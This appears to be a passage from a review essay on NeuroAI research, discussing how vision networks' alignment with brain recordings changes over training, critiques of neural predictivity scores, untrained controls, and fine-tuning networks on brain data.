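If a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units must correspond. Another theorem shows that when two networks without redundant units are aligned at their last layer, they are also aligned at the earlier layers, with vanishingly rare exceptions.

These theorems are consistent with early alignment but don't explain it. Early in training the error is high, so the task requires fewer units and the guaranteed share is low. The guarantee strengthens only as the error falls. If most of the alignment appears while the guarantee is weak, something else probably causes it, such as shared images or architecture.

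The theorems also require conditions that real networks and brains may not meet. Alignment extends back to earlier layers only if the two systems nearly agree at the last layer, which is doubtful for ImageNet networks and brains because networks' and monkeys' decisions agree only modestly. The theorems also assume that there are no redundant units. This is a strong assumption, since Huang and colleagues found that a network's internal responses can change a great deal while its answers stay the same. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how closely real networks and brains meet this assumption.

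They also conclude that the choice of similarity measure hardly matters for hard tasks. They make an exception for RSA and CKA in their usual forms, because a network can contain many copies of the same feature, which changes these scores without changing what the network can do. The theory therefore doesn't justify ignoring differences between RSA and regression in checkpoint studies.

The defence has better support in the brain areas and behaviour closest to the task. If the demands of recognition shape a network's features, the effect should be largest there. Accuracy correlates more strongly with alignment in IT than in V1, and behavioural alignment starts near zero and keeps rising with training.

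### What the strong and weak versions can survive

Scholte and colleagues believe their results directly contradict the strong version of the task-optimised idea, in which networks match the brain better in general as they get better at a task. The declines they found are also hard to reconcile with the weak version, which limits the improvement to brain areas involved in the task.

One of their two possible explanations is that the weak version is right, but their recordings barely cover the areas that matter. This is plausible because they had no fMRI data from object-selective cortex. However, this explanation doesn't account for the declines, unless those come from RSA's sensitivity to the proportions of a network's features.

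The other explanation is that naming ImageNet's categories only partly matches what people use their vision for. Networks and brains would then learn similar basic features but diverge later. The finding that more accurate networks agree less with monkeys' decisions fits this account.

IT is the best area for distinguishing the explanations. If missing brain areas are the problem, alignment with IT should keep rising with accuracy until the end of training. If the task is the problem, alignment should level off there too, and training on a task closer to what people do should prolong the rise. Results from fully trained networks suggest that both explanations are partly right, because alignment with IT rises with accuracy but the gains shrink among the most accurate networks. The weak version therefore seems sound up to moderate accuracy and doubtful beyond it.

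### Brain-like features as a stepping stone

Shen and colleagues report similar timing but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They ask whether getting better at a task makes a network brain-like, or whether a network has to become brain-like before it can get better. Because alignment rose before accuracy in MixNet, they favour the second hypothesis and describe brain-like representations as a possible stepping stone to performance.

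Alignment with brain activity also developed earlier than task performance in the Pythia language models, which were given captions of the photographs that people had viewed in the scanner. Alignment began to rise after about 1% of training and was stable by about 10%, whereas scores on two language tests reached half of their maximum only after about 10%.

Alignment can rise before accuracy without being necessary for it. General features of images could raise alignment immediately, while accuracy can improve only once the last layer has learned to use those and other features. In the middle layers of the language model Pythia, alignment even declined moderately after the first 10% of training.

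Two experiments changed alignment directly, and neither supports the stepping-stone idea. When Gokce and colleagues used brain data to raise a network's alignment, its accuracy fell slightly. When Huang and colleagues lowered a network's IT score, its answers hardly changed. But both groups started with fully trained networks, and brain-like features could be needed only early in training. A proper test would have to change alignment from the first epoch.

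### Criticism of predictive scores

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about the brain from a network's high scores at any stage of training. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) want researchers to build models that explain the results of experiments that change one variable at a time, instead of trying to build the model that predicts best.

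In ordinary photographs, many properties occur together, so a network that detects only fur may predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline of an animal. Early in training, a network that has learned textures but not yet whole objects could therefore get a high alignment score. Pictures that separate texture from outline, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, would show whether the network and the neuron respond to different properties.

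In their published reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree that networks often reach human accuracy through strategies unlike those of humans. They think that this problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but that better training data and learning algorithms can solve it. In another reply, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that lets researchers study a broad range of mental representations without neglecting individual phenomena. Neither argument depends on high accuracy being the cause of the match between networks and brain activity. A network could be a useful general model of visual features and still misrepresent how the brain turns them into a decision.

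*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* makes the more basic objection that the field never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted neural predictivity as a substitute, and then selected models to maximise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. The paper argues that high scores may mostly show which features suit linear regression, and describes a case where the best-fitting models did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

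If they are right, an early rise in the encoding score might mean only that the network's responses have become easier to use in a regression. That would weaken the argument from early alignment as much as the case for task-optimised models, because both assume that a higher score means a closer match to the brain. Canatar and colleagues found some evidence against the extreme form of this view. In IT, training improved scores mainly by making a network's prominent directions match neural responses better.

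Stricter tests could help settle what early alignment implies. Linear regression may be too flexible to tell the right mechanism from a wrong one, so *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes comparing models with brains through the kinds of mapping that relate one animal's responses to another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) requires a model to differ from a brain no more than individual brains differ from each other. A checkpoint that seems fully aligned under ordinary regression might fall well short of that standard.

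Researchers can also test whether a model can control neurons, in addition to predicting their responses. They use the model to design an image that should make a neuron respond strongly, then show the image to the animal. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that models with accurate predictions vary dramatically in how well they control neurons. If early and late checkpoints predict a neuron equally well but the late one controls it better, the later epochs have added something that the encoding score doesn't measure.

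### Choosing a checkpoint and a control

Researchers who use networks as brain models should score several checkpoints, because the finished network isn't always the best match. Checkpoints are easy to save at logarithmic intervals, with several in the first epoch, when much of the change can happen. Researchers should choose the best checkpoint, as they would the best layer, using different images from those used for the final score.

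The right checkpoint also depends on what the model is for. A network trained for one epoch may predict V1 activity as well as one trained for 90, using about a ninetieth of the training compute. Modelling the mistakes people make takes much more training, because behavioural alignment keeps improving as training continues.

Every study should also include an untrained control and check that the control isn't succeeding for a trivial reason. Jacob and colleagues found an example of this problem. When two objects appear together, a neuron in high-level visual cortex typically responds with the average of its responses to each object alone, so plotting the response to the pair against the sum of the two separate responses should give a slope of 0.5. The slope was 0.60 in the trained VGG-16 and 0.5 in the untrained one, but the untrained network matched the brain only because its units responded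 almost identically to every picture, with a correlation of 0.98 between the responses to any two natural images. If a unit responds the same way to each object and to the pair, the slope is automatically 0.5.

### Testing on unfamiliar images

A network that processes images as the brain does should still predict brain activity when the images change. Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, tested this with fMRI from five people who each played *Super Mario Bros.* for about 15 hours in the scanner. They trained small convolutional networks with the same basic architecture either to play the game for rewards, to imitate a particular player's button presses, or to reproduce the features of a network trained on ImageNet.

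During training, the encoding scores of the game-playing and imitating networks rose steadily with their skill, but the trained networks explained less than one percentage point more variance than an untrained network. Skill and alignment can therefore be closely correlated even when the effect is very small, so the correlation isn't strong support for the task-optimised idea on its own. Paugam and colleagues suspect that random features did well because the game's graphics were simple and repetitive.

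They also kept two levels of the game out of training. Every network predicted brain activity much less well on these levels, including the untrained network and a large one trained on ImageNet. The untrained network had learned nothing that could be too specific to the other 20 levels, so the regression must have generalised badly. In the journal's assessment, too, the evidence that training made the networks brittle is incomplete, because the regression could have overfitted. Tests of checkpoints on unfamiliar images therefore need to include the untrained network, to separate failures of the features from failures of the regression.

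### Fine-tuning on brain data

If ordinary training stops improving alignment, researchers can train the network directly on brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues first fitted a linear mapping from a trained network to the brain and froze it. They then adjusted the network's weights to improve the predictions, alternating between brain data and ImageNet so that the network could still classify images. They minimised a weighted sum of the classification error and the error in predicting brain responses.

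| Network | Alignment before | Alignment after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.529 | 0.535 | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| ViT-L | 0.539 | 0.547 | – | Lower than before |

The gain for ViT-S is small, but it is more than half of what the network would gain from being scaled up to the size of ViT-L. Fine-tuning on one dataset also usually improved scores on the others by up to 0.01 to 0.02, even across recording techniques, so the network wasn't just memorising one set of recordings. A control with shuffled pairs of images and responses confirmed that the gains depended on real brain data.

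The benefit of fine-tuning on brain data was largest for human fMRI and MEG and more moderate for the macaque recordings. Training on one of the two EEG datasets slightly lowered alignment, probably because those recordings are noisier than the rest. Responses from later visual areas helped more than responses from early ones, which again suggests that ordinary training leaves more room for improvement in later areas. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt benefited little and got worse on some datasets, so fine-tuning doesn't reliably improve alignment across networks.

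Alignment was still improving when the brain data ran out, so the plateau in ordinary training isn't a fixed limit of the architecture. Gokce and colleagues attribute the plateau to the training signal. The drop in accuracy fits this explanation, since it suggests that the features that improve brain alignment differ somewhat from those that improve ImageNet accuracy. However, any additional training with a competing goal could cause some of the drop.

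Fine-tuning on brain data could also test how much the later epochs of ImageNet training matter. If a network fine-tuned after three epochs matched the brain as well as one fine-tuned after 100, the epochs in between would have added little that brain data couldn't supply. If it matched less well, those epochs must have added something useful that didn't show up in the flat alignment curve.
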